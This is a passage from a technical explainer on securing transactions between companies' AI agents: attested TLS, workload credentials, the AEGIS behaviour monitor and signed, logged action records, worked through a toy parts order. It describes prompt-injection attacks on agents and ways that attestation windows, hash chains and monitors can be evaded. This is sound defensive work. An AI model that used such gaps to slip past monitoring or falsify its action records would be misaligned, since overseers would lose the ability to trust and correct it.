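The main practical danger of this approach is that a program can start using the connection too early. The connection is encrypted and works normally after step 1, before the supplier knows what is at the other end. The supplier's agent might send its customer-specific prices at 10:00:01, a second before the Attestation Result arrives. Sardar and colleagues prohibit this, but TLS does not enforce the rule.

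Sheffer and colleagues make a good point in favour of attestation during the handshake. If a TLS connection cannot be completed without acceptable Evidence, an application cannot omit the check by mistake. In Rudy's experience, however, remote appraisal slowed the handshake enough to cause timeouts, and TLS error messages were too brief to explain why an appraisal had failed.

Rosomakho suggests placing a gate between TLS and the application to block all data until attestation succeeds. This seems the most practical solution for agents, because one gate can protect many applications and a language model cannot skip it.

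An open-source implementation exists but is incomplete. *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, by Sardar and peg, describes a test with Intel TDX over QUIC, a transport protocol that uses TLS for its handshake.

### Where the SEAT working group stands

The IETF formed a working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), to standardise attested TLS. Its charter lets the group define extensions but not change TLS messages or how TLS derives its keys. Sardar argues that attestation during the handshake can't be secure without such changes. Sheffer and colleagues say that their binder is separate from the TLS keys. To comply with the charter, they replaced an earlier design that added a new message.

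Few participants at the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026 had studied the alternatives. According to the minutes, 7 people had read the latest revision of the handshake draft and 19 had not. When asked whether a draft on use cases was ready for adoption, 6 said yes, nobody said no, and 13 had no opinion.

The group last met in Vienna in July. The proceedings (IETF, 2026) list presentations on both protocol drafts, an architecture, and how to balance security against ease of deployment when choosing between protocols. On 21 July, Sardar (2026) presented the three binding levels to the group in *Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat*.

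The group has since adopted only the use-cases draft, dated 15 September on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page. The June text, the IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), already made binding the Evidence to the connection an essential goal for any solution. Both protocol drafts were revised, on 19 and 20 September, but they remain proposals by their authors. A company that builds on either one now may have to change its software later.

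### A binding check for the parts order

The supplier does not need to wait for a standard to check the binding, provided that the buyer's software supports the same method. It could put these rules in a gate in front of its agent:

1. The certificate must belong to the buyer.
2. The public key in the certificate must match the hash in the Evidence.
3. The binder in the Evidence must match the one that the gate computes from its own connection.
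4. The measurements must include the TLS software on the buyer's side.
5. No prices or orders may pass until the gate has received an acceptable Attestation Result.

The toy numbers show the difference between the second and third rules. Suppose the buyer's public key is 52, and the shared secret, 14, stands in for the exported value. The toy hash from the discussion of TPM registers joins the two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 97. On an honest connection, both sides hash 5214 and get 73.

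If the third company uses its own key, it fails the second rule. If it has stolen key 52, it passes that rule, but its connection to the supplier has the secret 13, so the gate computes 5213 → 72. The Evidence from the buyer's agent contains 5208 → 67, because the agent computed the binder on its own connection with the third company. The two results don't match, so the gate rejects the Evidence under the third rule.

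The passport model makes it harder to tie Evidence to a connection, because the buyer's agent obtains its result before the connection exists, so the result cannot contain a value from it. The result can name the agent's public key, but this protects the supplier only while the private key stays secret. For a 40,000-euro order, the supplier should ask for Evidence made on the connection that carries the order.

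If the same connection stays open from 10:00:00 to 10:04:00, the supplier knows that the order came from the attested endpoint. To learn about the new tool, it needs a second attestation, which it can request on that connection. If the connection drops at 10:03:00 and the agent reconnects, the gate must repeat the whole check, even though the earlier result is valid until 10:05:02.

The check may also reject honest buyers. Some companies route outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts it to look for malware and then encrypts it again. That creates two TLS connections, as an impostor would, so the binders do not match. Such a buyer would have to exempt its connections to the supplier from this inspection.

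## Deciding what the other agent may do

After the gate has matched the Evidence to the connection, the supplier still has to decide how much business to do with the buyer's agent. It needs to know what the buyer has authorised the agent to order and how much the supplier could lose if the checks are wrong.

The simulation by Nguyen and Husain gives a rough idea of how much such checks help when combined. With no defences, 43% of attacks failed. Adding identity checks, certificates, attestation and rules about permitted actions, in that order, raised the share to 49%, 61%, 76% and 84%. Nguyen and Husain filled in some of the values behind these totals without measuring them, but for the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share that failed rose from 40% to 80%. Honest tasks succeeded about as often with all the checks as without them.

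### A policy for the parts order

Suppose the buyer has given its agent a mandate, a signed statement that the agent may order parts worth up to 50,000 euros. The supplier could apply these rules from top to bottom and stop at the first one that fits:

| Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Refuse | The caller fails the certificate or binder check, the mandate does not cover the order, or any claim in the Attestation Result is contraindicated |
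| Accept | Every required claim is affirming, the Evidence is newer than the order, and the agent runs on a machine that a cloud provider has listed as its own |
| Accept up to 5,000 euros a day | Anything else, such as a warning, a missing claim, older Evidence or a server in the buyer's own building |

When the order arrives at 10:04:00, the supplier's only Evidence is about four minutes old, so the third rule applies. The supplier can accept an order for 400 parts, worth 4,000 euros, but it has to hold an order for 4,000 parts and ask for new Evidence. If the new Evidence covers tools, it shows the one enabled at 10:02:00, which nobody has reviewed. The Verifier issues a warning and the limit stays in place. The supplier then calls the buyer's purchasing manager, and they discover the disagreement before anything ships.

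The limit covers a whole day because the agent could otherwise place ten orders for 400 parts. The limit must also be an amount the supplier can afford to lose, because a buyer whose agent would fail the appraisal can withhold its Evidence and still qualify under the third rule.

If the mandate had been limited to 5,000 euros, the supplier would have immediately refused the order for 4,000 parts, even if the buyer's machine was uncompromised. Such a limit is probably the cheapest protection available to either company. However, the supplier still cannot tell whether an order within the mandate is intended or mistaken.

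The policy should also catch duplicates. In one of Nguyen and Husain's attacks, the attacker resubmitted a transfer approval that an agent had already processed. A rule against repeated transactions raised the share of these attempts stopped from 15% to 75%. The rule missed some because it relied on a transaction number that some models left out. The supplier's gate should therefore reject any order without an order number.

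### Putting attestation into ordinary credentials

Many companies already issue credentials to programs, and they can use attestation to decide which programs get them. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for these workload identities. Each name consists of a trust domain, such as the buyer's company, and a path that identifies the program. Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE, SPIFFE's reference implementation, checks a program's user account, the hash of its container image and information from the cloud platform before issuing a credential. An intruder's program on the same machine therefore can't get the agent's credential just by asking for it. Most of these facts come from the host, however, so the check is much weaker against a buyer that controls the host.

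The IETF's WIMSE working group is standardising workload identity more generally. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the issuer can use evidence from a TEE to decide whether to issue a credential, what to include in it and how long it lasts. The buyer's identity service could issue a five-minute certificate only after receiving an affirming Attestation Result. The supplier would receive an ordinary certificate and need no new software, but it would have to trust that the service had done the check.

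Several individual drafts address parts of this. *RATS for TWI* (Novak, 2025) specifies how a program in a confidential computing environment obtains its credentials through remote attestation. *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (Liu, Zhu and Jin, 2026) puts measurements in the identity token itself, so the supplier could apply its own policy without first fetching the full Evidence. *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) covers interchangeable copies of a program that share code and security settings. If the buyer ran ten such copies under one identity, that identity would not show which copy had placed the order.

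OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to a service, is getting a similar extension. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, describe this sequence:

1. The client program, here the buyer's agent, creates a key pair and may collect facts about its software and hardware.
2. It sends the public key and these facts to a client attester, usually a service that belongs to the same company.
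3. The attester checks them against its policy and signs a statement that contains the public key.
4. The agent signs a proof with its private key and sends both documents to the authorization server, which can then issue an access token.

The attester does not learn which supplier the agent is dealing with, which protects the buyer's privacy. But the supplier has only the buyer's word about the buyer's agent. The draft also lets a program without such a service act as its own attester, in which case the statement means very little. The attester also chooses when the statement expires. One sample statement in the draft lasts 24 years, which is surely a placeholder, but the supplier should set its own maximum lifetime for statements.

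All these credentials can leak. WIMSE reduces the damage by having the agent sign a new proof token for each message, so a thief who copies one cannot reuse it with another message. Kasselman and colleagues warn that these tokens are not inherently tied to the TLS connection, so the supplier still needs the binder. They also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could cause it to reveal them.

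### Keys released only after attestation

Another method is to withhold a secret until the agent passes its appraisal. In one of Mihalcea's use cases, a program starts without any passwords or keys and attests to a secrets service, which releases them only if the appraisal succeeds. The buyer could protect its order-signing key this way. A valid signature on an order would then imply that the agent had passed at least once, and the supplier would not need to appraise anything.

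If the buyer runs the secrets service, it can release the key to any program it likes, so having an independent company run it would be more convincing. Timing is also a problem, because a key released at 10:00:02 still works at 10:04:00, after the new tool has changed the agent.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a token vault that gives the agent only a reference to the credential. The vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. For the parts order, the vault could check the current list of tools before signing each order and cut the agent off immediately if something was wrong.

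### What MCP and A2A carry

Two protocols now handle much of agents' communication. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to one another. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed both in April 2026.

In A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it. But the publisher writes the card's claims about the agent, and no third party confirms them. A2A leaves decisions about permissions to other protocols.

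MCP supports OAuth over web connections, but it does not authenticate the caller separately for each tool. If the supplier offers tools for checking prices and placing orders on the same MCP server, an agent that has logged in to check prices can also place orders unless the supplier adds its own check. A tool call also contains no verifiable reference to the approval that justified it, so the supplier can't trace an order for 4,000 parts back to a decision by the buyer.

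These mechanisms cover identity and access, but not the model or prompt behind a request. Two companies that want attestation would have to add it to the underlying TLS connection or to the OAuth credentials.

### The handshake in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a handshake between agents. Microsoft's *ADR 0009* (2025), a record of a design decision, maps the handshake to the roles in RFC 9334:

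| RATS role | Part of the toolkit | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Agent's identity and handshake reply | A reply signed with the agent's key |
| Verifier | Function that checks the reply | A handshake result |
| Relying Party | Code that requests the check | The decision to continue or stop |
| Endorser | Endorsement registry | Unsigned statements about the agent |
| Reference Value Provider | Policy definitions | Values the agent has to meet |

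The Verifier sends the other agent a challenge, which can include a separate 16-byte nonce to prove that the reply is fresh. The agent returns the nonce in a signed reply. The Verifier rejects the reply if the nonce is wrong, checks the signature, and checks that the agent has the required capabilities and meets a minimum trust score.

The signed reply barely qualifies as Evidence. It shows that the agent holds a key, but the record describes no measurement of the agent's code, model or tools. An agent with a swapped model could presumably still pass, as one passed the identity checks in Nguyen and Husain's experiment.

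Microsoft acknowledges other gaps. The registry doesn't verify who made an endorsement, so the supplier should rely only on entries it has checked itself. The Relying Party also acts as the Verifier, so in the parts order the supplier would be judging the buyer on its own. The toolkit also reuses stored handshake results unless the caller asks for a fresh check. Still, the handshake needs no special hardware, and the mapping shows developers where real measurements could go.

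Nguyen and Husain examined this toolkit and several others and found no way for an outside company to see any checks on an agent's model and tools. Their own package is meant to fill this gap.

### Changes between the check and the order

The result issued at 10:00:02 stays valid for five minutes, whatever the buyer does to its agent in the meantime. If changes come at random at an average of two an hour, the expected number in five minutes is 2 × 5/60 = 1/6. The chance of at least one change is

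1 − exp(−1/6) ≈ 15%.

The chance of a change in the 238 seconds between the result and the order is about 12%. If the Evidence is only two seconds old, the chance falls to about 0.1%. These figures apply to ordinary maintenance at an honest company. A dishonest buyer can wait for the result and then make its change, so for that buyer the chance is 100%.

*Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025) proposes repeating attestation just before a high-impact operation. A party must be able to obtain fresh Evidence that covers both the machine and the agent's current state and is tied to the existing connection. The method should also avoid a complete new TLS handshake. The draft contains no protocol and expired in May 2026, but the SEAT group's July text on use cases includes both requirements, with payments as an example.

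For the parts order, the supplier would request new Evidence at 10:04:00 and learn about the tool before accepting anything. The buyer could still change its agent after signing that Evidence but before the supplier accepts. Mihalcea concludes that frequent attestation reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

Timing causes a second problem, because the agent chose the quantity before the supplier asked for Evidence. If the buyer had disabled the new tool at 10:03:59, a current list of tools would match the approved one, although the tool might have influenced the order. A TPM register would help, because its value would still reflect the change.

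A measured runtime that blocked any change while an order was open would be a better solution. More generally, Mihalcea would like a Relying Party to be able to confirm that all changes follow a policy it accepts, but knows of no current system that guarantees this.

### AEGIS: attesting what an agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for computing clusters that many researchers share. AEGIS compares an agent's actions with the job it is supposed to do, rather than measuring its configuration. It targets agents that have valid credentials but have been compromised by prompt injection.

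In AEGIS, each agent receives a profile of permitted behaviour covering files, network addresses, tools, running time and data sharing. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number in the cluster's scheduler. A monitor in the Linux kernel then records when the agent opens files, connects to the network or starts programs. The monitor sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which can slow the agent down, cut off its file access, suspend it or end the job.

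The team tested four attacks. In two, the agent read hidden instructions, either in a shared data file or in a temporary folder that another user's job could write to. The third used a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left data in a shared location for another to send out.

On a real server, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. The delay was that long because reports come once a second and the team started the attacks midway between them. Before detection, the agents had sent out a median of between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The kernel monitor adds more overhead in the worst case: programs that only opened files took 24% longer, and programs that only read files took 28% longer.

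The team ran further controlled tests on prepared traces. AEGIS again caught all four attacks, while a sandbox, a file audit and a network filter each caught two. File-path rules on their own caught none. Removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through, and one of those checks, a search for known injection patterns, is off by default. Because catching each attack depended on a check suited to it, the perfect score is weak evidence that AEGIS would catch attacks the team did not anticipate.

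AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but those actions came from only six workflows. Even if the six were a random sample, the true share of workflows with false alarms could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

The monitor's half-second response is fast enough to stop an agent from copying a large dataset, but too slow to stop an order for 4,000 parts, which fits into 50 bytes. The monitor would also detect only that the buyer's agent had contacted the supplier, which the profile allows. It could detect the new tool if the tool started an unlisted program or contacted an unlisted address.

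Li and colleagues assume an honest kernel and an honest cluster operator. In the parts order, the buyer is the operator, so the supplier would need hardware Evidence about the monitor before relying on its reports. The buyer would gain more from such a system than the supplier, because it could notice if somebody had hijacked its agent.

### When both agents attest

The buyer may also want to check the supplier. The buyer's order reveals what it is building and how urgently it needs the parts, and a compromised agent at the supplier could pass this on to a competitor. Mihalcea lists mutual attestation as a requirement when several parties compute something together from private data.

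Mutual attestation is two separate appraisals. Each agent is the Attester in one and the Relying Party in the other, and each side chooses its own nonce, Verifier and policy. A good result in one direction implies nothing about the other. The buyer might accept an unfamiliar tool on the supplier's agent because the order is small, while the supplier requires a full review.

One agent has to send its Evidence first, to another it has not yet appraised. The agents can reduce the risk by checking certificates beforehand and encrypting the Evidence for the Verifiers. Neither gate should release prices or orders until both appraisals have succeeded.

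### A chain of three agents

Suppose the supplier has appraised the buyer's agent and accepted its order. The buyer's agent hires a freight broker's agent, which passes the work to a carrier's agent. The carrier's agent then tells the supplier to send the goods to a different warehouse.

The supplier's Attestation Result describes only the buyer's agent. The buyer may have checked the broker, and the broker may have checked the carrier, but each would have used its own policy, and the supplier has seen neither result. The risk that at least one result is outdated also grows with the length of the chain. If each of the three agents changes independently, on average twice an hour, and each result is five minutes old, the chance that at least one agent has changed since it was checked is 1 − exp(−3/6), or about 39%.

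Authority is just as hard to trace. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, a principle called scope attenuation. If the buyer's agent let the broker spend 800 euros on freight, the carrier's agent should not be able to spend 900 or redirect the goods. OAuth can handle one step, using a token that names both the original user and the agent acting for them. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service trace the authority back to a person. Services also have no common vocabulary for permissions. "Manage shipment" might include changing the address at one company but not at another.

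Nguyen and Husain's simulation avoided part of this problem by attesting only the first agent that a request reached and using one shared program to track where each request started. Separate companies don't share such a program. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment should send a signature and certificate with every step and attest each receiving agent.

Signing a message can protect its content as it passes between agents. If the buyer's agent signed the order and everyone forwarded the signed original, the broker could not change 400 parts to 4,000 unnoticed. But the signature would not show what software the broker or the carrier was running.

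The supplier should therefore treat the carrier's agent as a new caller. It should require a certificate, Evidence made on the carrier's own connection, and a mandate from the buyer that covers address changes. If the carrier's agent can't provide these, the supplier can use the connection it has already checked to ask the buyer's agent whether the new address is correct.

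## Recording an action so that others can check it

The supplier's checks end when it accepts the order. Three weeks later, the two companies disagree about the quantity. The supplier's log shows 4,000 parts and the buyer's shows 400. An administrator at either company could have edited that company's log, so neither company has reason to believe the other's log. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, calls this kind of dispute "my-log-versus-your-log".

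A signed action record is better evidence because an outsider can check it without access to the agent or the company that ran it, though, like any signed message, it can still be false.

### A record of the parts order

Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes a format with one record for each action. The buyer's software could fill in the main fields like this:

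| Field | Value for the parts order |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:04:00 |
| Agent | Buyer's purchasing agent |
| Principal | SERVICE (the other choices are HUMAN, POLICY and SANDBOX_SIM) |
| Action | Place an order |
| Risk class | HIGH |
| Parameters | Hash of the order's contents |
| Verdict | EXECUTED |
| Rule | Name of the spending rule that the software applied |
| Position | Number of this record and hash of the one before it |
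| Signature | Signature made with the recording software's key |

Several fields prove less than their names suggest. The verdict EXECUTED, one of seven permitted, means only that the buyer's software sent the order or tried to. The signer chooses the value in the time field, and a reader cannot check it. The principal field gives a category and doesn't identify anybody. An optional field can name an approver, but the format does not authenticate that name.

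The quantity is missing because Toraman forbids raw tool arguments in the record. A plain hash would hide it poorly, because anyone who knew the rest of the order could hash it with every quantity from 1 to 10,000 until one matched. The format therefore also allows a hash that depends on a secret key. But then the supplier cannot check the quantity without the buyer's help, and a buyer with something to hide could claim to have lost the key. It would be better to put a random number in the order itself and have both companies keep the full text. An outsider could not guess the contents, and either company could later prove them.

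Before hashing, the software needs a canonical encoding, which is a single permitted way to write any given data. The texts {"quantity":4000,"price":10} and {"price":10,"quantity":4000} mean the same but have unrelated hashes. Toraman uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the names and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. The profile also rejects any record in which a name appears twice. This would matter for the order text too, because if it contained both "quantity":400 and "quantity":4000, one program might read the first value and another the second.

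The software then signs the hash of the record. The signature exposes changes by outsiders, but the buyer has the key and can sign an altered version.

Including the previous record's hash makes such a change harder to hide. TPM registers use the same method. In the example below, each record's contents are a two-digit number, and the toy hash from before (the remainder after division by 97) combines that number with the previous record's hash.

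| Record | Contents | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: price enquiry | 21 | 0021 | 21 |
| 1: order for 4,000 parts | 40 | 2140 | 6 |
| 2: question about delivery | 15 | 0615 | 33 |

Suppose the buyer later changes record 1 to an order for 400 parts, with the contents 04. Its hash becomes 67 (2104 → 67), but record 2 still contains the old hash, 6. Deleting record 1 also breaks the link.

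The buyer can repair the link by rewriting record 2, which gives 6715 → 22, and signing everything again. The new chain is internally consistent, so only someone who had already received the old final hash, 33, would notice the change.

| Step | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical encoding | Nothing by itself, but honest parties get the same hash | Every alteration |
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | Changes by the buyer |
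| Hash of the previous record | A change that leaves later records as they were | A rewrite of all later records |
| Final hash held by an outsider | Any change to the records up to that point | Changes to later records |

### Gaps that a hash chain cannot show

If the order is the last record in the chain, the buyer can delete it and the remaining records will still link correctly. Toraman's remedy is a checkpoint, a separately signed statement of the latest record's number and hash. A supplier with a checkpoint for record 2 would know that something was wrong with a chain that ended at record 0, but not whether the buyer had deleted records, kept two histories or made a mistake in signing. The checkpoint helps only if someone other than the buyer has it.

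The buyer can also keep two chains that differ from record 1 onwards, and show the one with 4,000 parts to the supplier and the one with 400 to an auditor. Both chains pass every check, so the supplier and the auditor can discover the deception only by comparing what they received.

Finally, the agent might place an order through a channel that the recording software does not watch. No record then exists, so the numbering has no gap. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as the supplier's records, can reveal the order.

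Toraman's strict rules also have a practical drawback. A verifier must reject any chain that does not start from record 0, so a buyer with 50,000 records would have to present all of them to prove the position of one. The supplier would then see when the buyer's agent had acted and what kinds of action it had taken for other business. The buyer could start a separate chain for each supplier, but it would then have more chains that it could leave out unnoticed.

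### A log that neither company runs

A transparency log addresses the problem of rewritten and duplicate histories. It is an append-only register, usually run by a third party, built so that outsiders can catch the operator altering or hiding entries. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how such logs can serve supply chains in general. The IETF published this architecture, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), in June as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard.

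With Toraman's profile, the buyer would register the order in four steps:

1. The buyer puts the record in a signed envelope that names the buyer and the chain to which the record belongs.
2. It sends the envelope to the log's operator.
3. The operator checks the signatures on the envelope and on the record inside it. If it cannot find the right key for either, it must refuse the record.
4. The operator adds the entry to the log and returns a log receipt, which is its signed proof that the log contains the entry.

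The operator doesn't check whether the order was really for 4,000 parts. But once the buyer has registered a record, it cannot withdraw that version. If the log publishes when it accepted each entry, the buyer also cannot pass off a record written three weeks later as one from the day of the order.

According to Toraman, nobody has yet published a reproducible test of these steps with an outside log.

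### Proving that an entry is in the log

A log receipt must be small so that the supplier can check one order without downloading the whole log. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a standard format for such receipts. An earlier draft, the IETF's *COSE Receipts* (2024), lists a binary Merkle tree based on SHA-256 as a structure that supports the necessary proofs.

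A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. Suppose a log has four entries with the values 52, 06, 18 and 73, where 06 is the hash of the buyer's order record. With the toy hash function, the calculation is

5206 → 65

1873 → 30

6530 → 31.

The operator signs the root, 31. To prove that 06 is in the log, the operator sends the supplier only 52 and 30. The supplier computes 5206 → 65 and then 6530 → 31, which matches the signed root. The altered record hashes to 67, so the supplier would get 5267 → 29 and then 2930 → 20, which does not match.

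This is an inclusion proof, and it needs one hash for each level of the tree. Each level halves the number of values, so a log of 1,000,000 entries has 20 levels (2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, plus the operator's signature and some labels. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take 32 megabytes. Doubling the log would add only one hash to the proof. Some of the newest entries need fewer hashes because the right-hand edge of the tree is incomplete; the last 64 entries in this log need only 12 each.

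A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the operator adds two entries, 44 and 90. They give 4490 → 28, and the new root is 3128 → 24. A supplier that kept the old root, 31, needs only the value 28 to confirm that the new log extends the old one. If the operator had replaced 06 with 67, the new root would have been 88, and the supplier would have noticed that it didn't match 24.

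An inclusion proof alone doesn't protect against a dishonest log operator, who could show the supplier and the auditor logs with different roots and give each of them a valid receipt. To detect this, somebody has to collect the roots that different readers have seen and ask for consistency proofs between them, but Toraman's profile doesn't assign this job to anybody. A supplier that gets the receipt from the buyer and never contacts the log is not protected against an operator who helps the buyer.

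Toraman and others confusingly call the action record itself a receipt. Here, the buyer's software signs the action record, which describes the order, and the log's operator signs the log receipt, which confirms that the record was registered in the log. A company can therefore have a valid log receipt for a false action record, or a true action record that nobody registered.

Registration may also reveal business secrets. Anyone who can read the company names in the log may be able to work out who the supplier's customers are. Mih suggests registering hashes instead of readable names and terms, but outsiders might still reconstruct a customer list from patterns in the log, and Mih has no complete remedy for this.

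### The competing drafts

Several authors proposed record formats in 2026. The three in the table are individual drafts without the IETF's endorsement. Anybody can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a record, called a capsule, that gives more information about the outcome. The order is "dispatched" when the buyer's agent has sent it. The buyer may call it "confirmed" only if the capsule includes a hash of the response its software received. If the supplier replied "4,000 parts accepted", the buyer's capsule would contain the hash of that sentence.

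| Draft | What it records | Who signs | What it leaves out | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toraman | One action, the verdict and a hash of the parameters | The recording software's key, and possibly a different key for the envelope | Proof that somebody approved the action or that it succeeded | Individual, revision 1, expires 16 February 2027 |
| Mih, capsules | One action, the checks applied to it and what is known of the result | Any number of keys, or none | Proof that the signer had authority to sign | Individual, revision 6, expires 28 May 2027 |
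| Mih, bilateral attestation | A request, the other company's decision and both acknowledgements | Both companies | The exact message format and how the companies exchange keys | Individual, revision 1, expires 20 January 2027 |

Another format, Acta, records decisions about access between machines. Toraman, whose profile competes with Acta, says that the two cover the same subject, but that Acta uses its own JSON format and needs an adapter before a SCITT log can accept its records. Other proposals would archive a whole agent session. Unlike a record of one action, a session archive could show how the conversation led to the number 4,000, but it would also disclose much more about the buyer. Mih's June version of the capsule draft mentions a possible compromise in which the agent's operator signs the records, an independent custodian keeps them, and the format supports redaction.

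For the parts order, the capsule seems more useful than Toraman's record. The capsule's hash of the reply ties the buyer's record to a message the supplier wrote. Mih also requires a capsule for every refused, blocked or failed action, so a buyer that followed the draft would have a record of the attempt even if its spending rule stopped the order.

A capsule can also name a configuration epoch, a period in which the agent's model, policy and runtime stayed the same. Mih recommends a special capsule at the start of each epoch. If the buyer counted enabling the tool at 10:02:00 as a configuration change, an investigator would see that the order at 10:04:00 came from the new configuration. But the buyer decides what counts as a change, and both the epochs and the special capsules are optional.

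Both formats use the Ed25519 signature method, but their envelopes identify it by different numbers. Mih requires −8, while Toraman requires −19 and tells verifiers to reject everything else, including −8. A verifier for Toraman's format would therefore reject a capsule's envelope even if its signature was valid.

Stability is a more serious concern for records that companies may need years later. In June, Mih's draft omitted empty fields from capsules before hashing. The current version includes them, and its verifiers must reject capsules in the older formats. A buyer that adopted the June version would have to keep the old checking software for as long as it keeps its records. Toraman's latest revision keeps the record's structure but tightens the acceptance rules, so some records that passed before now fail. Companies that adopt either draft should store the specification and a working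 verifier with the records.

### Where to put the recorder

Software inside the agent can record the most, because it has access to the user's request, the model's output and the tool call that follows. But an attacker who compromises the agent may also control the recorder and its signing key. Even without an attack, the record may be wrong if the recorder relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

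A gateway between the agent and its tools has a narrower view, but the agent cannot edit the gateway's records. In Mih's capsules, an action that passes through the gateway therefore gets a stronger grade than one that the agent's software merely reports as complete. To stop the agent from bypassing the gateway, the buyer can give the credentials for placing orders to the gateway instead of the agent.

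The supplier can record what it receives. The buyer can't tamper with that record, but the supplier has its own interest in the dispute and doesn't know what happened before the order reached it.

Records from all three places can help to locate an error:

| Where 400 became 4,000 | Inside the agent | Gateway | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread a request for 400 | Request for 400, order for 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
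| The new tool changed the order after the gateway passed it | 400 | 400 | 4,000 |
| The supplier's software misread the order | 400 | 400 | 4,000 |

The records are identical in the last two cases, and they would be the same if the supplier had falsified its entry. The companies could tell these cases apart if the gateway signed the order itself before passing it to the tool. If the tool changed the quantity, the signature would fail verification, and the supplier could reject the order immediately. If the supplier received a valid signed order for 400, it could not later produce one for 4,000.

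For the buyer, a gateway is probably the best single choice, because it resists tampering by a compromised agent and can record every order that goes through it. It is not enough on its own for the supplier, because the buyer runs the gateway and could alter its software. The gateway's signature would not reveal such a change, so detecting it would take hardware evidence about the gateway.

### Two signatures on one order

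Mih's bilateral draft has both companies sign. Its main example is an order from one company's purchasing agent to another company's agent, much like the parts order, and it would work as follows:

1. The buyer signs a request that names the supplier and covers the terms of the order. The request also includes a nonce, the time and a period of validity.
2. The supplier verifies the buyer's identity and checks the request against fixed rules before it acts.
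3. The supplier signs a reply with a hash of the request, the result of every rule and its decision. It may sign only one such reply for each request.
4. Each company signs an acknowledgement that it has received the other's statement.

Three weeks later, the companies compare what they hold:

| Signed evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A request for 4,000 parts and an acceptance with its hash | The buyer's agent ordered 4,000 and the supplier accepted |
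| A request for 400 parts and an acceptance with its hash | The buyer's agent ordered 400 and the supplier has no basis for claiming 4,000 |
| Two requests with different nonces, one for each quantity | The buyer's agent placed two orders, and the acceptances show which ones the supplier took |
| Only the supplier's own record | Neither quantity is proven |

The buyer's signature on the request is the decisive evidence. An acknowledgement shows only receipt, so a buyer that acknowledges an acceptance for 4,000 parts has not agreed to that quantity, but it can no longer claim that it never heard from the supplier. An alert buyer would also compare the hash in the acceptance with the hash of its own request and discover a mismatch before anything shipped.

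Either company can stop halfway through the exchange. Mih defines separate labels for a request whose delivery nobody could confirm, a missing reply and an explicit refusal to sign. If the buyer registers its request for 400 parts in a transparency log and marks the supplier's reply as missing, it has evidence of what it tried to order, but not that the supplier received the request. The draft also lets a supplier deal with a buyer that cannot sign, if the supplier's policy allows this and the record shows the lower level of assurance. For an order worth 40,000 euros, the supplier should insist on a signed request.

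Companies have long exchanged signed orders and receipts through systems such as AS2. Mih objects that those receipts show that a message arrived, but not what the recipient did about it. This criticism is fair when the dispute is about performance, but for a dispute about quantity, an older system that kept the signed order would probably be enough. Such systems are already in use, while Mih's draft still has no defined message format, so the two companies would have to agree on one themselves.

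The signatures establish what the agent sent, even if nobody at the buyer wanted it. If a prompt injection had changed 400 to 4,000 before the agent signed, the records would correctly show an order for 4,000 parts, and the companies would still have to settle who bears the loss. A thief with the buyer's signing key could produce the same evidence. Mih therefore requires a credential that links the key to the company, and recommends a dated log entry so that a verifier can later check whether the key was still valid when it was used.

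Careless wording could also cause a dispute. If the parts come in packs of ten, both companies could sign an order for "400 units", with the buyer meaning parts and the supplier meaning packs. The signatures would match, but the companies would disagree about whether the order was for 400 or 4,000 parts. The signed order should state the number of individual parts, the price of each and the total price, because a total of 4,000 or 40,000 euros would leave little doubt about which quantity they meant.

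## Linking the record to the machine that produced it

A signature on an order shows which key signed it, but not what software held the key. The buyer could replace its approved gateway with a program that orders 4,000 parts and records 400. If the new program had the old key, its records would pass every signature and hash-chain check.

Attestation evidence can show that the approved gateway was running at 10:00:00, but it contains nothing about an order that came four minutes later.

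Sokolov calls the signed record an action evidence package and compares it to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes. Hardware Evidence is more like the flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. This comparison slightly overstates what the hardware does, because a flight recorder takes readings from the aircraft's instruments, while a TPM accepts whatever hash the software gives it.

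### Putting the record into the quote

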